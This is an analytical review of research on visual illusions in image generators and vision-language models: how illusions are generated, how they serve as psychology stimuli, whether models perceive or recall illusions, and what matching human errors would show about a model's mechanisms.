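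A second score, concealment, measures whether CLIP can match each view to the right caption. A score of 0.5 means that it can't tell the two views apart, and 1 means that it matches them with certainty. The average was only 0.567 in a test of the method's settings on 50 other pairs, but the score depends heavily on a scaling constant. If a view has a similarity of 0.28 to its own caption and 0.24 to the other, the score is 0.98 with a constant of 0.01 and 0.64 with a constant of 0.07. The score is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how often people would recognise both subjects.

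Burgert and colleagues also use CLIP, together with an automatic rating of how attractive the pictures are. *PTDiffusion* (2025), a method for hiding one picture inside another, adds a user study, but it measures aesthetic quality.

A psychology study that needed anagrams for its experiments gives a better idea of how often the pictures work. For *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone generated several thousand pictures with Geng and colleagues' method, sorted them by hand, and kept six that people could clearly identify as one object in one orientation and another object when turned. This suggests that most of the pictures weren't good enough to use, though it doesn't give a success rate, because the experiments needed only a few good pairs of objects.

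Averaging is part of the reason. A noise prediction with its sign reversed points towards pictures that are more probable under the caption, so averaging two predictions approximately raises the average of the two log-probabilities. But a picture that fits one caption much better than the other can have the same average as one that fits both equally well. For example, log-probabilities of −10 and −30 have the same average as −20 and −20. Some of Geng and colleagues' random samples favoured one caption. *Diffusion-based Visual Anagram as Multi-task Learning* (2024) therefore treats the views as competing tasks. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) adds that the predictions can disagree about the structure of the picture, especially in models that work on compressed pictures and use few steps.

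### What does an anagram show about the model?

Geng and colleagues' method needs a model that can estimate how well a noisy picture fits a caption, and there must be pictures that fit a different caption in each of two orientations. It doesn't require the model to process illusions much as people do, although Geng and colleagues see the method as building on evidence that generative models do.

One of their own tests used a random orthogonal matrix, which mixes all 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's compressed grid, as the second view. The program still produced reasonable pictures, though of lower quality. No person could see the second subject without a computer to apply the matrix, so the method works even where human perception plays no part. People can see both subjects in an anagram because the chosen transformation is one they can carry out by turning the page.

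An anagram also differs from the duck-rabbit because people see only one of its subjects at each orientation. Burgert and colleagues explicitly exclude figures that have several interpretations when viewed the same way. The network makes each prediction from a single caption, and ordinary arithmetic combines the predictions, so the method doesn't require the network to select a reading. An anagram therefore shows that one image can be likely under two captions, but not that the model alternates between two readings as people do.

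A closer test of ambiguity would leave out the captions. Researchers could add a moderate amount of noise to the duck-rabbit and let the model restore it many times. The model would be treating both animals as plausible readings of the figure if some restorations were clearly ducks and others clearly rabbits, but not if all of them were blends. Even a set containing both animals would not show the alternation that people experience, because each restoration starts afresh, while a person's perception switches during continuous viewing.

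### Colour illusions with a chosen target

Gomez-Villa and colleagues generate illusions in which two identical patches appear to have different colours. They build on their finding that DDIM inversion shifts equal targets in the direction people see. The user chooses where the targets go, their true colour O and the value k that each should appear to have. DeepFloyd then generates a picture from a text prompt, and at every step the program computes a loss. For a single target and colour channel, with their settings, it is

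loss = 0.5 × |average of (z_t + O) − k| + 1.0 × average of (z_t − O)²

where z_t is the noisy picture and both averages cover only the target. The first term pushes the target towards the value it should appear to have. The second keeps it close to its true colour, so that it doesn't look out of place. The program changes z_t slightly to lower the loss, five times per step, and the network then continues removing noise.

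For example, a mid-grey target that should look lighter might have O = 0 and k = 0.2. If the average of z_t over the target is 0, the loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the average is 0.2, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.04, so the loss is only 0.04. The program therefore makes this target lighter at the intermediate steps. If a second target has k = −0.2, the program makes it darker.

As printed, both terms of the loss depend only on pixels inside the targets, so lowering the loss changes the background only indirectly, because the network draws the background around targets that are temporarily lighter or darker than their true colour. For targets of uniform colour, the program pastes the true colour into the enlarged picture at the end. The two targets are then physically identical, so any difference people see must come from the surroundings.

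To test the method, the researchers made 40 illusion images and 40 control images, for which they left out the push towards different appearances. Fifteen people with normal colour vision looked at the images one at a time, in random order, and judged whether the two targets were identical or different:

| Share of "different" answers | Illusion images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64% | 13% |
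| Median | 67% | 7% |
| Standard deviation | 16% | 14% |

The median illusion image misled 10 of the 15 observers, and the median control image misled 1. The controls also show that people don't simply answer "different" whenever two patches have complicated surroundings.

This is evidence that the quantity in the loss tracks how colours look to people. It is stronger evidence than the darkening scores on BRI3L, because it compares new pictures with controls and uses people's judgments. But the observers said only whether the targets differed, not how. If a target meant to look lighter looked darker, the answer "different" would still count as a success. This could happen if the network surrounds a lightened target with other light things, as in many photographs, because the pasted grey would then look darker by contrast.

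The push could also work more simply, by making the surroundings of the two targets more different, since almost any such difference produces some contrast effect. Giving the first term more weight reportedly strengthened the illusions according to ODOG and CIWAM, but these filter models also respond to differences in the surroundings. An experiment in which people adjust a separate patch until it matches each target would be more informative. Their settings should rise and fall with k.

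Before this, Roy and colleagues generated brightness illusions by putting keywords in Stable Diffusion's prompt. According to Gomez-Villa and colleagues, these illusions could appear anywhere in the image and were limited to conventional patterns such as gratings. Mao et al. (2025), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, have since automated the production of realistic colour illusions and made 19,000 to test vision-language models.

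### Generated illusions as experimental stimuli

Anagrams solve an old problem for psychologists. Pictures of elephants and rabbits differ in shape and texture as well as in the size of the animal, so it is hard to tell which difference affects people's responses. An anagram shows both animals with the same pixels.

In *Controlling for everything*, Firestone and Boger (2025) used anagrams to study the familiar-size Stroop effect. People judge which of two pictures is larger on the screen, and they are usually slower when the larger picture shows the smaller object. The effect still appeared with anagrams, as did people's preference for larger views of larger objects. But the anagrams did not produce the visual search advantage that earlier studies had found for objects of a different size.

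Turning a picture still changes some of its properties. Davis (2026), in *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects*, points out that in every anagram, the orientation that showed the large object had the higher centre of mass. Davis made plain silhouettes from four of the five anagrams and ran the task with 31 people. They were 9 milliseconds slower when the larger shape had the lower centre of mass, whereas the mismatch in Boger and Firestone's first experiment slowed people by 21 milliseconds. The 9-millisecond delay remained after Davis removed trials in which recognising the shapes could have caused it. Davis concludes that centre of mass explains part of the original effect. It might explain more, because responses were faster with the silhouettes, and the silhouette effect was larger relative to the variation between people (0.84 standard deviations against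 0.67).

Boger and Firestone's study of animacy, or whether something looks alive, includes a control for such problems. With anagrams such as dog–boot and elephant–sofa, people found an animal among objects, or an object among animals, 76 to 124 milliseconds faster than among things of the same kind. With featureless blobs that kept each picture's orientation and proportions, the advantage was 2 milliseconds, and with written words there was none. The blobs filled in gaps such as those between an animal's legs, so they controlled less closely for outline than Davis's silhouettes did. All the living things in these pictures were also natural and all the others were made by people, so the difference between natural and manufactured things could also explain the results.

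Anagrams can also test other networks. For *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures. Each pair arranges the same 16 square patches in two ways, to show a wolf and an elephant, for example. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly, which would happen by chance about once in 81 pairs. Two vision transformers of the same size had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (75% and 76%), but the one trained to match pictures with captions scored 78% on the anagrams and the one trained on labels scored 24%.

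This test also helps interpret the shape bias that Jaini and colleagues measured. A network can raise its shape bias by relying less on texture, without recognising shapes any better. Training on pictures with altered textures raised shape bias considerably but barely changed the anagram score. Both pictures in a pair contain the same patches, so ignoring texture can't help a network name them, and it has to use the way the patches are arranged.

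### Can image generators draw a classical illusion on request?

Drawing a Müller-Lyer figure takes more precision than drawing a rabbit because the two lines have to be equal, and small errors matter. Poom measured a Ponzo illusion of only 5.6%. A generator would nearly cancel an illusion of that size by making the lower target 5% larger than the upper one, and nearly double it by making the upper target 5% larger.

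The second error is easy to miss, because the figure would look like an especially strong illusion. Neither a person nor a model that judges pictures can check such a figure by eye, so someone has to measure the lines or read the pixel values of the greys.

No published test seems to have checked whether current image generators can make new illusions, but benchmarks of other tasks that require exact drawing suggest they would be unreliable. In *GenPuzzle* (2026), Seedream 5.0 Pro had the highest overall score, 40.6. It scored 96.2 on Sudoku but only 2.1 on spatial generation. Seedream, Nano Banana 2.0 and GPT Image 2 all scored about 29 to 33 on mazes, where they had to draw a continuous path without altering the maze.

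*GenOlympiad* (2026) tests nine abilities, including following instructions that contradict everyday experience. Under its strict scoring, Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0, so some of the failures come from how the generator interprets a request. Better prompts might get it to draw the right kind of figure, but there is no reason to expect them to make two lines exactly equal.

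Researchers who need classical illusions draw them with ordinary code. Watanabe used Python for all 25 figures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) adapted Pyllusion, a program with one setting for the strength of the inducers and another for the true difference between the targets. Setting the true difference to zero guarantees that the targets are equal, whereas an image generator prompted to make them equal may not do so.

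## When a vision-language model names an illusion, does it see it or remember it?

Researchers can test a vision-language model by showing it two lines and asking which looks longer. Most of these models combine an image encoder with a language model, which receives the encoder's output and the question and writes the answer.

A model can answer a question about the Müller-Lyer figure without comparing the lines, because the famous illusions and their explanations are in its training data. A typical explanation says that the lines are equal but that the line with arrow tails looks longer. A model that answers "equal" may therefore have compared the lines accurately or recalled the text, and a model that picks the line with tails may have a bias like the human one or have recalled the same text.

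A high score on illusion questions doesn't show whether a model sees the illusions or remembers them. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 71.49% of the IllusionVQA questions correctly, but *Vision Language Models are Biased* warns that models like it may have memorised the common figures. Half of the study's 396 illusion pictures are therefore altered to reverse the right answer. In one altered Ebbinghaus figure, the central discs really differ in size.

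### Pictures that only resemble illusions

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on ten illusions, including the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, the duck-rabbit, the checker shadow and the Kanizsa triangle. For each, Ullman made an "illusion-illusion", a picture that resembles the original but doesn't mislead people. The Müller-Lyer arrows had shafts of very different lengths, a grid contained real grey blobs, and an ordinary duck replaced the duck-rabbit. A simpler control picture tested whether the model could answer that kind of question at all.

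An answer scored 1 if it matched what a person would say and 0 otherwise. For the real illusions, a model could score 1 by giving the illusory answer or by pointing out that the picture was an illusion. A person should score close to 1 on all three kinds of picture.

The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, did well on the real illusions, but they also reported most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. They even reported some of the controls as illusions, though Ullman had not designed those to resemble illusions. The other five models were closer to giving the same answer for every picture, which scores about 0.5 on average.

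When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", the three leading models treated nearly all the illusion-illusions as illusions. Their answers may reflect the false statement in the question. The plain questions contained no such statement, and Ullman attributes the mistakes on those to the models matching the pictures to similar ones from training. The study used one picture of each kind per illusion, so it can't show how much a picture has to change before a model's answer changes.

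### Adding a real difference

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, varied the change in steps. Their test, VI-Probe, covers 27 illusions of size, colour or brightness, and orientation. It starts from 870 original pictures, in which the targets are nearly always equal, and adds three kinds of variant:

- **Perturbed:** the inducers stay, but the targets really differ, at ten strengths.
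- **Original control:** the targets are equal and the inducers are gone.
- **Perturbed control:** the targets differ and the inducers are gone.

The models answered two opposite questions about each picture, such as whether two lines are the same and whether they are different. Polarity-flip consistency is the share of pictures for which the two answers are opposite, as they should be. Polarity-flip accuracy is the share for which both answers are correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92% on consistency and 61% on accuracy, so for 31% of the pictures its answers were consistent but wrong. The smallest model in the open-weight Qwen family gave the same answer to both questions for 47% of the pictures. Its errors are weak evidence about its vision, because it often failed to handle the wording.

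The next table counts a picture as correct only if both answers were right:

| Model | Inducers, equal targets | Inducers, real difference | No inducers, equal targets | No inducers, real difference | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7% | 23.1% | 89.0% | 30.3% | 0.81 |
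| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2% | 17.8% | 91.7% | 23.8% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

R, the illusion multiplier, compares how much accuracy changes with and without the inducers:

R = |accuracy on originals − accuracy on perturbed| / |the same difference for the controls|

For GPT-5, this ratio is (91.7 − 4.5) / (96.6 − 52.2), or about 1.97. Sun and colleagues interpret a value well above 1 as memory overriding the picture, a value near 1 as competition between perception and memory, and a value below 1 as weak vision. By this interpretation, GPT-5 answers from memory, Claude Opus 4.1 has perception and memory competing, and the Qwen models have trouble seeing the differences.

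GPT-5 answered "equal" for nearly every figure with inducers, whether or not the targets were equal. Without the inducers, it found about half of the real differences. A person fooled by the illusion would make the opposite error and call the equal targets different.

The other two diagnoses are weaker. An R of 1 means only that accuracy changes by the same amount with and without the inducers. In Claude Opus 4.1, the inducers lowered accuracy by 21 points for equal targets and by 22 points for different ones, but this could also happen if the inducers merely made the picture harder to read. The low R of Qwen2.5-VL-3B mostly reflects how few pictures with inducers it got right, whether the targets were equal or different.

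The models are also more alike than their R values suggest. With inducers present, accuracy on equal targets and accuracy on unequal targets add up to about 96% for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and to about 94% for Qwen3-VL-235B. A model that ignored the targets and said "equal" at some fixed rate would total 100%. So none of these models told equal targets from unequal ones any better than a model that never compared them, though they differed in how often they said "equal". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 on the perturbed pictures, and the paper describes it as relying on the current input, but it got the unaltered illusions wrong more than half the time.

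Without inducers, GPT-5 and both Claude models averaged 69 to 74%, so the inducers cause much of the failure. They might trigger a memory of the figure or add clutter that hides small differences. Tests with neutral inducers would separate these explanations. The crosses that the HMAX experiments put at both ends of each line, for example, add clutter without forming a famous figure.

Sun and colleagues also removed the targets, left only the inducers, and asked the usual question. GPT-5 always answered as it does for the full figure, for both the Müller-Lyer arrows and the Ebbinghaus circles. This answer is reasonable for the arrows, because the remaining heads and tails still mark out two equal distances. But the Ebbinghaus question was about two orange circles that were no longer there, so GPT-5's answer to it is the best evidence in the study that the model was answering from memory.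 The Claude and Qwen models all scored zero on that Ebbinghaus test.

The results at different perturbation strengths are harder to interpret. The paper reports that GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from 70% to 25% as the perturbation became stronger, though a larger real difference should be easier to detect. It also reports a constant 62-point gap between the control and illusion curves, which can't be right if the control curve falls by 45 points and the illusion curve stays between 0 and 5%. The averages in the table are safer to rely on.

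### What an instruction changes

In a further test on the size illusions, Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely on "direct visual perception". GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on figures with a real difference, but fell from 98% to 14% on figures with equal targets.

They conclude that the instruction switched GPT-5 from memory to visual analysis, which revealed an ability that memory had suppressed. But a model that compared the targets accurately would not fail on 86% of the equal ones. A simpler reading is that GPT-5 now answered "different" for most figures with inducers, though not for every picture, since its accuracy on controls with equal targets stayed at 100%. A person who reported only what they perceived would also say that equal lines in a Müller-Lyer figure look different. So the instruction may have led GPT-5 to answer how the targets look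 rather than whether they are equal.

Changing the picture helps more than changing the instruction. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, wrote a program that weakens or removes the inducers before the model receives the picture. In a competition with 630 pictures, Claude Opus 4.6 then got 90.48% right, using the majority of five answers for each. This supports the idea that the inducers cause many of the errors, but the program also does part of the judging. In the Poggendorff figure, a bar hides the middle of a slanted line and people misjudge where it comes out. The program calculates the line's path and draws the hidden part. The prompt for the Müller-Lyer figure also told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic, so some of the score comes from making the model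 readier to say "equal".

### What is there, and how does it look?

Watanabe asked separately about what was true of a drawing and how it looked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 460,800 answers about 300 new drawings of 25 illusions, with the inducers present, reversed or removed. Each model answered with and without "thinking", in which it writes out intermediate reasoning first.

The models received eight versions of each question:

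1. a false fact, such as that the bottom line is slightly longer, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"
2. a neutral question about which line looks longer
3. the same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances
4. a question about which line is actually longer
5. the appearance question, with the information that the picture is an illusion
6. the appearance question, with the kind of illusion
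7. the appearance question, with the illusion's name
8. the appearance question, after the statement that the lines are equal

The fourth version almost eliminated the illusion answers, while the eighth did not:

| | Haiku | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers when told the truth and asked how it looks | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
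| Illusions with an effect tied to the picture, out of 25 | 6 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

The last row refers to the eighth version of the question and depends on two measures. For figures with two targets, Watanabe calculated the share of answers naming a side that named the illusion side. A model that always answers "top" would score 50%. Sonnet with thinking scored 85% after being told the truth, so its answers mostly followed the inducers. Haiku without thinking scored 55%, close to what a fixed preference would produce.

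For yes/no questions, such as whether the picture seems to move, the measure is the share of illusion answers for the illusions minus the share for the matched controls. Watanabe found clear cases where the models answered by recognising the figure. The Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings are still pictures that seem to move, and both models said they moved or shimmered even in versions without the feature that causes the effect. Both also called the Fraser spiral a spiral after Watanabe had removed the twist that makes its circles look like one. The models gave the illusion answer for each of these controls 94 to 100% of the time. They also reported a triangle in 90 to 100% of cases when the Kanizsa pacmen faced outwards, and Sonnet did so more often for this control than for the real illusion.

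Results for Rotating Snakes were mixed. In 92 to 100% of cases, the models said that the control, in which people see no movement, was rotating. But when Sonnet with thinking was asked the neutral question about the direction of rotation in the real figures, 99% of the directions it named were the ones predicted for people. Haiku named the same direction regardless of the drawing.

The results for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, simultaneous contrast and the checker shadow give more support to the idea that models see the illusion. When Watanabe reversed the inducers, the answers changed to match, except in Haiku without thinking. Sonnet also kept giving the illusory answer when the question included a false statement pointing the other way, although it usually accepted such statements on control pictures.

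The Ponzo figure is as famous as these, yet Sonnet's answers did not lean either way overall. We would expect Sonnet's score of 46 to 50% if it often gave the textbook answer, that the upper line looks longer, even when the figure is reversed so that the lower line looks longer.

A model could correctly answer the question about the physical fact without comparing the targets, because the targets in the illusion figures were always equal and "equal" is also the textbook answer. Watanabe tested real differences of 10% only in pictures without inducers, where three of the four settings chose the correct side in at least 99% of cases. GPT-5 failed on pictures with both inducers and a real difference. Adding such pictures would show whether the newer models compare the targets or repeat the textbook answer.

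### Pictures the model can't have memorised

Testing a model on new pictures rules out memory of a particular image, but not of the effect it shows. Mao et al. generated colour illusions automatically and found biases similar to those of human vision in all the models they tested on them. A model could still have learned from text that a patch looks lighter on a dark background.

*IllusionBench+* (2025) combines real scenes with "trap" pictures because leading models may already have learned the classic figures. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 650 photographs of misleading real scenes. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 61% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. Zhao and colleagues found the photographs by searching the web for "optical illusions in the real world", so many may have appeared online with an explanation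 of the trick. The photographs also have no matched controls, so a wrong answer may come from ordinary trouble recognising the scene.

A stronger test needs an effect that hardly anyone has written about. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a drawing with a short line, tilted 23.5 degrees, inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots along the right edge. People judge which dot the line would hit if it continued. The correct answer is the top dot.

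They first checked whether models recognised the drawing. Four models never named it correctly in 80 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures correctly every time, so these two models could name illusions they had learned.

Then 131 people and five models answered two separate questions about the dot, counting once from the top and once from the bottom. The illusion index combines the two:

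index = ((answer from the top − 1) + (11 − answer from the bottom)) / 2

It is 0 for the correct dot and 10 for the dot at the other end. The averages were:

| | Index |
|---|---|
| People | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 7.78 |

Only 6 of the 131 people named the top dot when counting from the top, and the models did so in 2 of 299 attempts. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues conclude that all five models share the human bias.

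The drawing is poorly suited to showing this. The correct dot is at the top of the column, so every possible error goes downwards, and a match in direction means nothing. Always choosing the middle dot would give an index of exactly 5, and choosing at random would give 5 on average. Three of the five models scored between 4.91 and 5.17. A 1968 experiment provides independent evidence of a bias in people, who saw nearly horizontal lines as closer to horizontal than they were. Testing the models for a bias would require drawings in which the line points to a dot in the middle of the column, as the researchers themselves recommend.

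### Tracing the error through the layers

To find where the error arises in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the same researchers made 68 drawings with lines at 17 angles and trained linear probes on the activations of the model's image encoder. The probes recovered the angle with an average error of 2.2 degrees. Another probe, trained on the numbers that the language model receives from the encoder, located the correct dot with an average error of 0.61 dots. The model's answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top. So the encoder represents the line accurately, and the error arises at a later point.

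The researchers searched the language model with a logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which word the model would favour if it stopped there. They started the model's answer with a fixed phrase and tracked the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 through its 64 layers.

With the opening "The line would hit the", the correct digit, 1, became the most likely answer in layers 35 to 45, where its probability peaked at 0.4 to 0.5. It fell behind between layers 45 and 63, and in the final layer its probability was 0.04, against 0.29 for 5. With the opening "The topmost dot is the", 1 remained the most likely answer through the final layer and reached 0.94. The researchers conclude that the model works out the correct dot and then overwrites it in the late layers, but only when it has to make a visual judgment. In image generators, by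 contrast, the trace of an illusion seems to lie in inner layers and fade before the output.

I don't think the experiment shows that the middle layers had found the right dot. The digit 1 also rose there when the opening was about the topmost dot, where the line plays no role. The digit may be the first candidate whenever the model is about to number a dot. The researchers ran this test on only one drawing, whose answer is 1, so they could not check whether the middle layers would favour 6 for a line that points to the sixth dot. Counting from the bottom would not help, because the answer would then be 11, which also begins with 1.

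A probe trained on the correct dots can also learn to convert an angle into a dot by itself, so its success doesn't mean that the encoder represents the target dot. The language model might receive the angle but fail to compute where the line ends up. Activation patching could test both points. If researchers replaced the middle-layer activations with those from a drawing whose line points elsewhere, and the answer changed to match, the model would at least be using information about the line.

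Prompts had little effect unless they stated the correct answer. The average answer was dot 5.45 without help, 5.35 when the prompt named the illusion, 5.20 when it asked the model to ignore prior knowledge, and 4.20 when it gave a hint against the error. Stating the correct answer brought the average to 1.35. The researchers also tried 390 short introductions that told the model, for example, that it was a sniper or an octopus, and the average stayed between 5.52 and 6.40. They compare this to how an illusion persists for people who know the truth, but such prompts would also have little effect on a model that can't extend a line.

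Outside illusions, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied pictures such as an ostrich with three legs. When two Qwen models gave the familiar count instead of the real one, a probe had favoured the real count in an earlier layer in 49.8% of cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger. The late layers don't always favour familiar knowledge, though. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), models were asked the usual colour of objects pictured in the wrong colour. The usual colour gained probability in the middle to late layers, but the colour in the picture often replaced it at the end.

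### Perception, memory or a learned description?

Memory of the figure explains why the answer stays the same when the picture changes, as with the spiral without its twist, the outward-facing pacmen and GPT-5's "equal" for lines that differ. It doesn't explain why Sonnet's answers switch sides when the inducers do.

Perception would explain the switch, because the inducers would distort the model's comparison of the targets. But a learned description would explain it too. A model that has learned the sentence "the line with arrow tails looks longer" could find the line with tails and name it. It would need to look at the arrows, but not to misjudge any length. A check before the main experiment fits this explanation, because the illusion's name and typical answer appeared in the summaries of the models' thinking before the models replied. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't separate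 a perceptual bias from learned descriptions of appearance.

Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues propose a broader version of the second reading. People's perceptual errors enter the training data through the captions and labels they write for pictures, so a model could absorb a general tendency toward those errors without any text about a particular illusion. That tendency might explain an error on an unfamiliar figure, if researchers can show that the error is more than a preference for the middle dot.

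The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion could help separate perception from a learned description. Descriptions usually say which line looks longer, but seldom by how much at a given fin angle. Researchers could shorten the line with tails in small steps, ask the model each time which line looks longer, and record when it switches to the other line. They could repeat this at several fin angles. If the switching point moved with the angle as it does for people, a simple rule that the line with tails looks longer would not be enough to explain the answers. That rule would be the better explanation if the model kept choosing the line with tails until it was obviously shorter, whatever the angle.

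VI-Probe uses graded differences, but its questions are about whether the targets are equal, while Watanabe's study has questions about appearance but no graded differences in its illusion figures. Watanabe's drawing program already has settings for the length and angle of the fins, so an experiment combining graded differences with questions about appearance would mainly need a setting for the true difference between the lines, and volunteers to judge the same pictures.

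## When does sharing an illusion show that a model sees as people do?

A vision-language model may judge the line with arrow tails to be longer because something distorts its comparison of the two lines, or because it has learned which line people choose. Other image models can make the same error as people through very different processes. How much a shared illusion shows therefore depends on which of three increasingly strong conclusions someone wants to draw.

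A model makes the *same error* as people when the inducer shifts its output in the same direction as their judgments, and by a similar amount. To establish this, researchers need matched controls and people's judgments of the same pictures, but they don't need to know why either error occurs. This is enough for some purposes. For example, a designer who wants to predict which of two logos will look lighter on a web page can use any model that makes the same errors as customers.

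The *same computation* claim adds that the error comes from the same kind of processing in the model as in people. It has to name a particular process, for instance that both subtract a local average of the surroundings from each grey square. Researchers would then have to change the figure so that this process predicts a different result than its rivals do, and check that both the model and people show the result it predicts. They would also need evidence that the bias inside the model causes the error.

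*Same experience* means that the square on the white ground looks darker to the model, as it does to a person. None of the illusion experiments on image models tests this directly, because they measure outputs and activations. Sun and Dekel point out that even in people, a biased response or a change in neural activity need not mean that the experience has changed, so they call their own finding about the scintillating grid a test of "illusion-like response geometry". Researchers can at least ask people what they see. A denoiser doesn't report anything, and a vision-language model learned to describe appearances from text that people wrote, so it might say that a square looks darker whether or not it experiences anything. Proof that a model does the same computation as people would help only if combined with a theory of which computations produce experience, and philosophers disagree about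 that.

### How much is one match worth?

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that a network judges brightness by a human-like mechanism. A match with people changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a match with a human-like mechanism) / (chance of a match without one)

A network can make the grey square on white either darker or lighter, so one that shifts the squares without a human-like mechanism will match people about half the time. Even if a human-like mechanism always produces a match, the likelihood ratio is only 1/0.5, or 2. One match therefore raises the odds of such a mechanism from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. A tiny p-value makes the direction of the network's shift more certain, but it can't raise the ratio above 2.

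Five independent matches each double the odds, for a total factor of 32. The odds become 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. Matches are independent if, for a network without a human-like mechanism, the result on one figure doesn't help predict the result on the next.

This condition often fails. Suppose that all five figures are contrast illusions and that networks without a human-like mechanism come in two equally common types. One type has a filter that exaggerates differences between neighbouring areas, and it matches people on all five figures. The other blurs the picture and matches people on none. Half of these networks then match people on all five, so the ratio is 2, the same as for a single figure. If each result is the one expected for the network's type only 95% of the time, the ratio rises to about 2.6, so the five illusions provide little more evidence than one.

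A better test would use one contrast figure and one assimilation figure, such as the Dungeon figure, where the target looks more like its surroundings. Either type of simple filter would match people on both only if one result departed from the filter's prediction, which happens about 5% of the time (0.95 × 0.05). The ratio is then about 21, far higher than for the five contrast figures. More elaborate filters such as ODOG reproduce some illusions of both kinds, so matching people on both figures would be evidence only against the simple filters.

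Misses are stronger evidence than matches. If a human-like mechanism produces a match 90% of the time and other mechanisms do so 50% of the time, each match multiplies the odds of a human-like mechanism by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), but each miss multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). One miss therefore cancels nearly three matches. The small restoration networks that Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained matched people in 11 of 15 cases. If the other four count as misses and all 15 as independent, the odds change by a factor of 1.8¹¹ × 0.2⁴, or about 1.03, so the result barely favours either explanation.

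Matching the strength of a human illusion is better evidence of a human-like mechanism than matching its direction. Poom measured a contrast illusion of 27% in people. If a network without a human-like mechanism were equally likely to produce any strength between −50% and +50%, it would land within five points of 27% only 10% of the time. A match that close could therefore multiply the odds that the network has a human-like mechanism by 10.

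A match with people is weaker evidence if researchers choose which layer to report after seeing the results. If they test ten independent layers, each with an even chance of matching people, at least one will match 99.9% of the time, so reporting only that layer provides almost no evidence that the model sees as people do. Real layers are not fully independent, since each builds on the one before, but the problem remains unless researchers pick the layer in advance or confirm the match on new figures.

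### What is an illusion evidence of in people?

The odds example assumes that the human mechanism is known. Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that for most illusions it isn't, and that trying to reproduce illusions in networks may therefore be premature. Vision scientists don't know whether illusions are "bugs" or features of the visual system, and if they are bugs, a good model of vision could leave them out.

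Crowding is their example of an effect that a model can't leave out. People find it harder to recognise something at the edge of vision when other objects surround it. Objects rarely appear alone, so any system that recognises them has to cope with crowding. In one task, people judge whether the upper of two vertical lines is shifted to the left or right. A square around the lines makes this much harder, but adding a row of further squares makes it easier again, an effect called uncrowding. Many networks fail to reproduce uncrowding, and adding a stage that divides the picture into separate objects can fix this, so the test provides evidence for some designs and against others.

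Lonnqvist and colleagues see no equivalent for illusions. No network reproduces all of them, so every network would fail a test that required them all, and nobody can say which ones to require instead. The human data don't settle this either, because illusion strengths correlate only weakly across people and some people aren't deceived by certain illusions at all.

This is a strong objection to any overall illusion score. If a network matches people on 15 of 25 figures, the score doesn't show whether the ten it missed matter. The objection is weaker for a single figure whose human cause vision scientists have partly worked out, and Lonnqvist and colleagues agree that researchers could model illusions case by case. It is weaker still when the aim is to learn how the network works. Comparing a network's estimates for a square on black and the same square on white shows whether the surroundings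 affect them, whatever causes the illusion in people.

Some researchers propose treating networks as a different species with its own vision and studying how that vision differs from people's. Some networks recognise objects without an explicit stage for separating them, which shows that recognition doesn't require such a stage. Similarly, we can infer from the 17-layer denoiser that a network can restore photographs well while showing almost no illusions.

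### Similar scores, different mechanisms

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that similar results do not establish similar mechanisms. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock although the two work in entirely different ways.

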